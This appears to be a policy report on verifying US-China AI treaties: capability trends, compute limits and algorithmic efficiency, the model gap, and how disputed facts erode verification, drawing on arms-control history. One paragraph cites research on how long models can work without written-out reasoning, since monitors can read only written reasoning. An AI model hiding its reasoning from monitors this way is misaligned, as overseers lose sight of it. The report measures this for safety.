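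Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four series and found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in three: Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The fourth, a machine learning benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady pace. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. They therefore give an official worried about cyberattacks good evidence that the danger is arriving faster, but they are weaker evidence for one worried about biological weapons, because no computer can check whether a novice has grown a virus.

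Whether AI progress has accelerated depends partly on how acceleration is defined. Ho and colleagues counted a trend as accelerating if its slope at least doubled, and their method found a break in April 2024 at which the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of that threshold. In tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations in which none had occurred. A detection could prompt a closer look, but it would be a poor trigger for automatic treaty obligations, because a government that disliked the result could reasonably call it a false alarm.

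### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters disagree about whether the recent pace will continue, fall back or speed up again. The simplest method is to extend the trend. Ho and colleagues did this in late 2025 and projected a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is wide because small differences in the growth rate compound. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it will reach about three working weeks by October 2028, compared with about 25 working weeks if it doubles every 131 days.

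People who expect a slowdown point out that training compute cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely, because chips, electricity and money are limited. Reasoning models also improved unusually fast at first, partly because developers had used little computing power for reinforcement learning, the training behind these models, which rewards successful attempts. Once this training takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If they are right, the doubling time should rise back toward six or seven months.

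Others expect progress to speed up when AI systems do most AI research themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median estimates of when this will happen range from 2028 to 2033. They add that a feedback loop could then produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of such systems. Early dates support its policy, but that is no reason to dismiss them, because they come from other people.

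So far, progress has tended to be faster than forecast. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have given a slightly low prediction. Their own forecast of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on Epoch's present index, has been more accurate. The best score rose 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a rate of about 15 points a year.

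A narrower forecast underestimated the pace of progress. One group of researchers measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for safety because a monitor can read reasoning only when it is written out. Using data up to April 2026, they expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their later paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from the autumn of 2026, at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The test was close to saturated, so the true figure could be between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the level they had expected by 2028.

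METR's trend lines have been harder to judge. Projected again from GPT-5, the slower doubling time gives a horizon of about 7.5 hours for July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and the faster one gives about 13.5 hours. METR's standard estimate for that model was 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. Both projections fall within that range, so negotiators cannot use the measurement to decide which trend to plan for.

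### How a compute limit expires

Governments could try to avoid these disputes by limiting training compute, the usual proxy for capability, instead of capability itself. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI verification can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) defends this approach for the near term because a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished. But better methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces, so a limit on compute does not reliably limit capability.

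Suppose a treaty permits training runs up to some amount of compute, L, and a dangerous capability needs k times as much today. If better methods divide that requirement by a factor g every year, then after t years the capability needs

k × L ÷ g^t

A developer that obeys the treaty can reach the capability once this has fallen to L. That happens when g^t = k, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

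t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

If the capability needs ten times the permitted compute, the limit lasts about 5.7 years when g is 1.5, 2.1 years when g is 3, and one year when g is 10. When g is 3, halving the permitted compute makes the limit last only about eight months longer.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Chips also improve, offering about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year. Better chips make a forbidden training run cheaper and easier to hide, though they don't make a limit on operations go out of date any sooner.

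Ho and colleagues estimated g by separating the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They compared models of different sizes within the same family, because these share a training recipe, and found that capability rises by about 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Capability at fixed compute was rising by about 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

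The weakest part of the estimate is the 0.168, which comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. One family suggests that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress, and g rises to about 20. Another family gives a g of about 4. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1, which means no improvement, to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

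Small-scale experiments, however, suggest slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. In its small training runs, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. The paper also attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So g may be low for years and then jump, and a treaty limit could appear to be holding until one discovery used up most of its margin.

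| Estimate | g, the yearly fall in compute needed | Years before a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | about 1.35 | 7.7 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | about 3 | 2.1 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 3.3 to 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | about 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 (never to 0.6) |
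| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | about 9 (3 to 40) | 1.0 (2.1 to 0.6) |

A reasonable central estimate for g is between 3 and 6, so a tenfold margin would last between sixteen months and about two years. The small-scale result deserves less weight for treaty purposes because it comes from runs of about 10^16 operations, ten billion times smaller than a threshold of 10^26. All these figures are based on models from 2025 or earlier, so g is probably higher now if AI is speeding up the search for better methods.

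Each side also has reasons to prefer a particular value of g. The United States has more advanced chips, while Chinese developers have concentrated on efficiency, as Chinese commentators point out. A fixed limit on compute would reduce the American advantage but not the Chinese one. An American negotiator who believes that g is high could conclude that the limit favors China and will soon be useless. A Chinese negotiator might argue that g is low to make the limit look durable. Published estimates of g vary enough that each could cite a credible one.

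Developers can also raise capability without training anything new. A model can do more when it spends more compute on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and choosing the best. If this extra effort is worth as much as m times more training compute, the limit lasts ln(k ÷ m) ÷ ln(g) years. When k is 10 and g is 3, an m of 3 cuts the life of the limit from 2.1 years to 1.1. The value of m depends on the task, and monitoring only training would not detect the change. Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make models trained at any fixed limit more capable over time, so their draft agreement also restricts research into those methods.

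### The gap between American and Chinese models

The US and Chinese governments watch the gap between their countries' models at least as closely as the overall pace of progress, and estimates of that gap range from two months to more than eight. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

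Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a widely used set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. V4 Pro beat Opus on three mathematics competitions. But on CAISI's own unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60, and on a non-public set of abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 and Opus scored 63. Private tests deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data.

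However, Chinese officials can't examine CAISI's private test, and CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer. Its estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them for their results. Epoch AI's index also supports the estimate, giving V4 Pro almost the same score as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

Converting a gap in scores into a gap in months involves further choices. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. An analyst can count back to the American model with the nearest score above or below it, or compare smoothed trend lines.

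The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch gave it a score of 157.3 points. The leading American model with the nearest higher score came out 4.4 months before Kimi K3, and the one with the nearest lower score came out 5.3 months before it. At the American frontier's average rate of progress, Kimi K3's 5-point gap to Claude Fable 5 also equals about 4.4 months. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score affects the estimated lag more than the choice of method does. Comparing the score's 90 percent range with the dates of the American scores gives a lag of about three to seven months.

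A day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, which might now have collapsed. Moonshot claimed that its model was comparable to the best American ones, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Within a week, the British and American testing institutes published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts, it never produced an exploit that let it run its own code on the target, which the best American models did about 20 times.

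The gap between US and Chinese models had narrowed but not closed on general benchmarks, and it remained wide in one of the fields that worry governments most. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily described China's position relative to the US quite differently. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that put the performance gap at about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. But the article acknowledged Chinese weaknesses too, quoting another Chinese expert, Yu Xiaohui, on demanding reasoning and original innovation, and a Tsinghua professor on China's need to catch up in advanced chips.

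Percentages are a poor way to express such a gap, because many of the scales have no natural zero. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers, Stanford HAI recorded 1,503 points for Anthropic and 1,449 for the Chinese company Alibaba in March. Alibaba's score was 3.6 percent lower, but adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink that percentage without changing anything about the models. The 54-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. The gap was larger on CAISI's scale in April, when the best American model had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Casual users may barely notice a gap that matters a great deal to someone attacking a network.

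Former American officials give figures close to CAISI's but draw different policy lessons from them. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months in June and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, estimated about six months in October but cautioned that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

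All these figures describe released models. Chinese companies may hold models back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A government that compares public models could misjudge the gap that matters most to it, and only the developers know by how much. The gap can also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind as the United States tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

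### Belief in a lasting lead

A lead of a few months seems unimportant to someone who expects the follower to catch up, but not to someone who thinks the first country to reach a certain capability will stay ahead for good. Daley argues that mutual warning is attractive when both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a long monopoly. If a lead could become permanent, warning the rival weakens the leader's advantage, so the leader has no reason to join a mutual warning treaty, even though the follower may welcome one.

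A rough calculation shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose a government values mutual warning at 1 unit, because it reduces the risk of a dangerous surprise, and a permanent lead at 20. Suppose also that signing the treaty would end any chance of winning that lead. The treaty is then worth signing only if that chance is below 5 percent. An official who puts it at 1 percent should favor signing, and one who puts it at 20 percent should oppose it, even if they agree on every benchmark score.

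Forecasts of a short race raise that probability. If AI systems automate AI research by 2028, the country then in front might pull away before the other can respond. If the leader made 1.9 years of progress every year, the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic's research, and its rival made one, the lead would grow by almost eleven months a year. It would stop growing if the rival got equally useful tools a few months later. Since 2023, Chinese models have always matched any given American model within 14 months. This is evidence against a permanent lead, but it comes from a period when people did most of the research.

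Some American politicians talk as if even a small change in the lead would be dangerous. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were concerned about China eroding the American lead. This does not prove they expect a permanent monopoly, since they could worry about a rival's progress for ordinary military or commercial reasons. In September, Johns Hopkins University researcher Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile" (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). If so, Washington may soon have the same reasons to welcome a treaty as a country that is behind.

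Scher and colleagues also expect that progress could become very fast, but they oppose racing. They think nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so the country that built one first would not hold a lasting advantage and might not survive. They estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so they want both countries to stop together. They disagree with those who want to race mostly about whether the winner would stay in control, and better measurements of the pace of progress would not resolve that.

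## How disagreement about facts weakens verification

A treaty can fail over disputed facts even when every party wants it to work and nobody lies. The damage tends to build in four steps. First, the parties cannot agree on what to limit, so they either give up or sign wording that each interprets differently. Second, when monitoring begins, they draw different conclusions from the same alarm. Third, skeptical officials demand stronger checks before they will call verification adequate, then keep adding demands. Finally, each side comes to believe the other is disputing the facts in bad faith.

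### Choosing what to limit

Inspectors can check only whether a country follows the rule that negotiators wrote. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips, including security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually give rival states confidence in each other's compliance, although engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. But they warn that someone must separately determine whether the rule addresses the danger.

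Suppose the United States and China disagree about which models are dangerous but sign a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 operations, because no other number is acceptable to both. Two years later, a Chinese company uses 10^25 operations to train a model that breaks into computer networks better than any model available when the treaty began. Inspectors correctly report that the company obeyed the cap. China considers the matter closed, but the United States signed the treaty to prevent cyberattacks and thinks China has exploited a loophole. Because the two governments never agreed on which models are dangerous, they now argue about compliance.

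The United States and the Soviet Union did not get even that far with anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, on the list of banned systems. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that. The Americans, in turn, worried that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. The talks had already stalled when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente in December 1979.

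### Reading the same alarm differently

Suppose the parties agree on a cap, and sensors at a data center in one member country record electricity use typical of a forbidden training run. Two other members must interpret the reading. Beforehand, one put the chance that the country was cheating at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent. Both accept that such a reading is ten times as likely if the country is cheating as if it is innocent.

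The rule from the start of the report multiplies each government's odds that the country is cheating by ten. The suspicious government starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. The trusting government starts at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, which become 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. The suspicious government now thinks the country is probably cheating, while the trusting government still thinks it is probably innocent.

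They may also disagree about the alarm itself. The trusting government's engineers might argue that a commercial service answering millions of users can produce a similar pattern, so that the signal is only twice as likely under cheating. Its odds then rise only to 2 to 99, or about 2 percent. The difference matters more as alarms accumulate:

| Independent alarms | Suspicious government, ratio of 10 | Trusting government, ratio of 10 | Trusting government, ratio of 2 |
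|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 71% | 9% | 2% |
| Two | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| Three | 99.6% | 91% | 7% |

If both governments accept the ratio of ten, three alarms bring their estimates close enough for them to act together. If the trusting government uses a ratio of two, it will need seven alarms to conclude that cheating is more likely than not. The alarms must also be independent, since three alarms from one faulty sensor provide no more evidence than one.

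In a treaty between only two countries, the accused government knows whether it cheated, so its stated estimate carries little weight. The accuser has to persuade its own legislature, its allies and neutral governments, which will also start from different estimates. Without their support, the accuser may find it hard to impose any penalty except leaving the treaty.

### Which disputes shared data can cure

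Whether more data would help depends on why the two governments disagree. Political scientists have studied such disagreement as a cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could settle and avoid the losses of war. He imagined two states dividing $100, either of which could pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if each is sure it would win, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. At $20 each, a deal becomes impossible once the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent.

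Fearon considered three explanations for such conflicting estimates. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, analysts may read a complicated situation differently, or one side may have private information. He considered only the last explanation fully rational, because perfect reasoners with the same information should reach the same estimate. The two sides do not simply tell each other what they know, he argued, because each can gain by misrepresenting it. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better settlement, so its rival discounts what it says. Verification has the same problem, since a government that had secretly trained a forbidden model would deny it in the same words as an innocent one.

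The idea that rational people should converge comes partly from a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). Suppose two people have the same priors, meaning the same beliefs before they see any evidence. If their later estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on indefinitely.

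An example adapted from *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2005) shows how countries with different intelligence can disagree about whether another country is cheating. Suppose there are six equally likely situations, and the country is cheating only in situations 1 and 2. Canada's intelligence can always identify situation 1, but it can't tell 2 from 6 or distinguish among 3, 4 and 5. The real situation is 2, so Canada knows only that it is 2 or 6 and puts the chance of cheating at one half. Japan's sources have narrowed it to 2, 5 or 6, so Japan puts the chance at one third.

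Canada then announces its estimate. Japan reasons that in situation 5 Canada would have ruled out cheating, so Japan eliminates situation 5 and raises its own estimate to one half. The two governments now agree, and neither has revealed its intelligence. Governments could in principle settle many disputes this way while protecting their sources. But each would have to trust the other's announcement, understand what kind of sources lay behind it and start from the same beliefs as the other, and rivals seldom do all three.

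Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, dropped the assumption of common priors. In their model, two nations bargain while fighting and disagree about which would eventually win. Disputes after a long war are less likely to lead to fighting than disputes after a short one, which fits the idea that a long war gives both sides more shared evidence. Fey and Ramsay objected that different priors explain very little about why nations fight. They argued that if the difference comes from education or experience, it is really a difference in information, and a theory should explain it. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that their approach was a useful way to study how rational opponents with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements.

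Fey and Ramsay also showed that countries with common priors can still come to disagree. In another of their examples, two countries both put the chance of an event at one third, then both learn that a particular situation is impossible. One had already ruled it out, so its estimate stays at one third, while the other raises its estimate to one half. A published inspection report could likewise create disagreement between two governments that had agreed before reading it.

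In practice, it matters more to negotiators whether the parties agree on what a signal means. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) modeled people who watch an endless series of signals. These people eventually agree if they know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, but even slight uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave them disagreeing forever.

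*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes an example that can be adapted to a treaty. Suppose the suspicious government expects a cheating site to set off alarms on 30 percent of days, and the trusting government expects 32 percent. Both expect far fewer at an honest site. Each also allows a small chance that the sensors behave in some way it doesn't understand, in which case it could infer nothing about cheating from the alarm rate. After many years the rate settles at exactly 30 percent. This matches the suspicious government's prediction for a cheating site exactly, so it becomes almost certain of cheating. The rate matches neither of the trusting government's predictions, so that government concludes that the sensors are unreliable and returns to its original 1 percent estimate of the chance of cheating, which leaves the two governments further apart than before they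 had the data.

Shared data can end a dispute that arises because one side has private information, if that side can disclose it safely. It can also end a dispute between parties with different starting estimates, provided they agree on what the signals mean. If they don't agree, they have to test the measuring instrument before relying on it, for example by carrying out one training run of a permitted size and one of a forbidden size at the same site and comparing the readings. Shared data cannot settle a dispute over how much risk a government ought to accept.

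### Deciding how much verification is enough

That last question has to be answered before anyone can call verification adequate. Suppose a cheater gains G if it escapes detection and loses L if caught, and let d be the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay when

d × L ≥ (1 − d) × G

which means that d must be at least G ÷ (G + L). If the gain equals the loss, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nineteen times the loss, the chance must be 95 percent. A government that expects a secret training run to bring a permanent lead will therefore demand far more inspection than one that expects rivals to catch up within months, even if both trust the same sensors. Their dispute about the pace of AI has become a dispute about inspections.

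Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. The faster a state could arm in secret, and the more those arms would change the balance of power, the more closely others must watch it. A ban on all of a country's nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would matter more.

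Requiring a monitoring system to catch more violations can also make each alarm less informative. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of violations and flags 2 percent of innocent sites. An alarm is then 40 times as likely at a site that is cheating as at an innocent one, and it would raise the trusting government's estimate of the probability of cheating from 1 percent to about 29 percent. Officials who want to catch 95 percent of violations could make the same sensors more sensitive, but this might raise the false alarm rate to 10 percent. An alarm would then be only 9.5 times as likely at a cheating site, and would raise the government's estimate to only about 9 percent. The system would miss fewer violations, but governments would have more reason to argue about the ones it caught.

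Technical work cannot determine how much verification is enough. Nancy Gallagher (2003), in *The Politics of Verification*, studied American and international debates over limits on nuclear testing. As Daley summarizes her history, instruments and evasion techniques set the range of plausible answers, and political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. In early 1963, for example, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three, and seismologists had produced neither number. Gallagher concluded that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification is appropriate, and that major treaties would still depend on compromises and coalitions.

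The standard for verification tends to rise partly because a treaty usually needs the consent of legislators, military officers and intelligence officials, and any group that can block it can ask for more. Opponents can keep proposing new methods of cheating, and supporters have to answer each one. Changes in the wider relationship between the parties can also undo a standard that everyone had accepted. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasted this with engineering, where "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved".

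A system for detecting violations of an AI treaty goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. An official who demands new checks may be responding to a real change in the technology or looking for a way to block the treaty, and colleagues will have trouble telling which.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

Governments could meet almost any verification standard if they let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman explain that governments rarely do this because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. The inspected state cannot be sure that its rival will not use that knowledge, so it limits access.

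Coe and Vaynman describe a transparency–security trade-off: monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Suppose Washington will sign only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, and the most access that Moscow considers safe gives a 70 percent chance. No level of access satisfies both sides. A new instrument that gives an 85 percent chance without exposing anything more would make a treaty possible.

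Negotiators achieved something like this in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. In the early 1980s, American officials had proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually decided that such inspections would expose their own secrets too. They later suggested inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Around the same time, the Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.

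The great powers' naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have been harder to verify without inspections. Britain refused to accept inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

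Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control assumes that monitors may miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, and that both sides know how much a successful cheater would gain. Coe and Vaynman conclude that states would always reach a deal if monitoring exposed no secrets. That may be too hopeful for AI, where negotiators may disagree about what an alarm means or how much a cheater would gain. If they do, even unlimited access might not produce a verdict that both sides accept.

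The trade-off is also much harsher for some technologies than for others. Daley draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has little to do with other industries. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, so inspectors have to look closely and may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, but the inspected side can safely grant less if the technology is also deeply integrated.

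AI software resembles the fermenter in both respects. Daley puts the large computing clusters that train AI models somewhere in between. They are easier to monitor than a biology laboratory, but the same cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and military programs. Inspectors checking one training run might have to learn how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis.

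### From disagreement to bad faith

When governments disagree in public about an event, as the United States and China do over an alleged Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nur, each has to explain why the other rejects its reading, and the explanation is often unflattering. By Aumann's theorem, two governments that started from the same beliefs, reasoned well and stated their estimates honestly should come to agree, so a persistent disagreement means that at least one of those conditions has failed. A government sure of its own honesty and competence can conclude that the other side is lying, although the two may have started from different beliefs.

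Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows how damaging that mistake can be. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors who were looking for weapons of mass destruction. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Much of the obstruction was meant to protect the regime, because the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to the office that had hidden the weapons programs, but that office also handled Saddam's personal security. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of guilt, even though some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might be protecting itself.

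Those officials missed that, under the belief rule, refusing inspectors is evidence of a weapons program only if a guilty government is more likely to refuse than an innocent one. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has a weapons program, and that a guilty government is three times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. A refusal then raises the estimate to 75 percent. But if an innocent government that fears a coup would refuse just as often, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

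Designers of AI verification will have to decide how to treat a party that refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaty members could presume the party has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The Iraq case favors the second option, because members can then penalize a refusal without claiming to know the reason for it. Presuming guilt would be especially risky in AI, where an innocent government has good reason to keep inspectors away from its most valuable models.

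### How the problems feed one another in AI

Daley argues that in AI these difficulties form a loop, so that progress on one can make another worse. He considers a hypothetical treaty that would require the United States and China to declare every large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. Each side fears espionage, so it restricts the data it provides. The restricted data leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to argue for a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

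AI can extract sensitive information from records shared for verification. Software that searches compliance records for a forbidden training run may also show how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how often its chips fail. Combined with satellite images and hiring records, these details could reveal a country's development schedule. A government also has to consider what better software might extract from the same records years later.

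Suppose a monitor can catch 70 percent of violations from hourly figures on electricity use, and new software would raise this to 90 percent. If the software could also identify the military's projects, the inspected country might release only daily totals. The new software would catch 60 percent of violations from those totals, so the monitor would have less assurance than before despite its better tools.

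No AI treaty exists, so nobody has observed the whole loop, though each link has a precedent. Britain's fear of exposure blocked inspections, and opponents of a nuclear test ban repeatedly used doubts about detection. But the INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reverse the process by finding a measurement that confirms compliance and reveals little else. Daley calls this quality filterability, and would also let the inspected side check what monitors had collected and kept. He calls it a conjecture that monitoring computing clusters could achieve this against a determined state, and expects such monitoring to slow the loop rather than break it.

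The loop also depends on both governments wanting an agreement. Daley acknowledges that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

### Are factual disputes a cover for politics?

Some critics think the main obstacle to arms control is political, not technical disagreement over sensors and thresholds. David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, argues more moderately that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully consider how to enforce one. If this is right, governments that oppose a treaty will keep finding technical problems with it, and solving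 those problems won't win their support.

The debate over banning nuclear tests offers some support. Opponents of a ban warned that a cheater could weaken a bomb's seismic signal by exploding it in a large underground cavity. Such decoupling was physically possible, so the uncertainty was real, but it also served a political purpose. Daley notes that opponents could assume the conditions most favorable to the cheater and treat any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as reason enough to reject a ban.

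But opposed goals have not always prevented agreement. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful treaties have served several aims at once, including disarmament, stability and one side's advantage. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible, and that states that had expected deception sometimes take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive verification. Coe and Vaynman report that arguments over inspections delayed the INF Treaty after negotiators had settled other terms. Governments looking for an excuse to avoid a treaty would have been unlikely to keep working on inspections until they had one.

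Political positions also depend partly on facts, such as how far China is behind. Much of the current opposition in Washington does not need disputed facts as a pretext, because the Trump administration openly rejects global governance of AI. Technical work is unlikely to persuade officials who object to global governance in principle, but it could influence those who object because of what they think China can do.

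One sign that helps distinguish sincere doubt from a pretext is whether doubters say in advance what evidence would satisfy them and accept it when it arrives. Suppose that sincere doubters raise a new objection 30 percent of the time after getting the evidence they asked for, because the first check sometimes exposes a real flaw, and that people using doubt as a pretext do so 90 percent of the time. A single new objection would then be weak evidence of bad faith. An observer who began with even odds should put the chance of a pretext at 75 percent after one new objection and 90 percent after two.

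Observers can also check whether a government applies the same standard when the result suits it. If American officials used a benchmark to justify export controls but called it meaningless when a treaty would rely on it, their technical objection would be much less credible. A government that sincerely believes a factual claim should also be more willing to accept terms that would put it at a disadvantage if the claim proved wrong.

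Internal records are the best evidence of a government's motives, but they usually become available too late to help negotiators. British cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings show that both governments resisted inspections partly because they feared exposing a weakness they could not admit in public. An outside observer could have mistaken either refusal for hostility to arms control itself. Leaders are better placed to judge whether their own side's objections are sincere. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet leadership examined its military's resistance to inspections, attributed it mostly to bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and accepted on-site inspections.

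## Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes, 1958–1963

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Much of the argument was about whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from both sides first agreed on a system for policing a ban, then disagreed after new measurements arrived. Seismology, the study of the waves that earthquakes and explosions send through the ground, advanced quickly in the following decade, so we can now tell who was closer to the truth.

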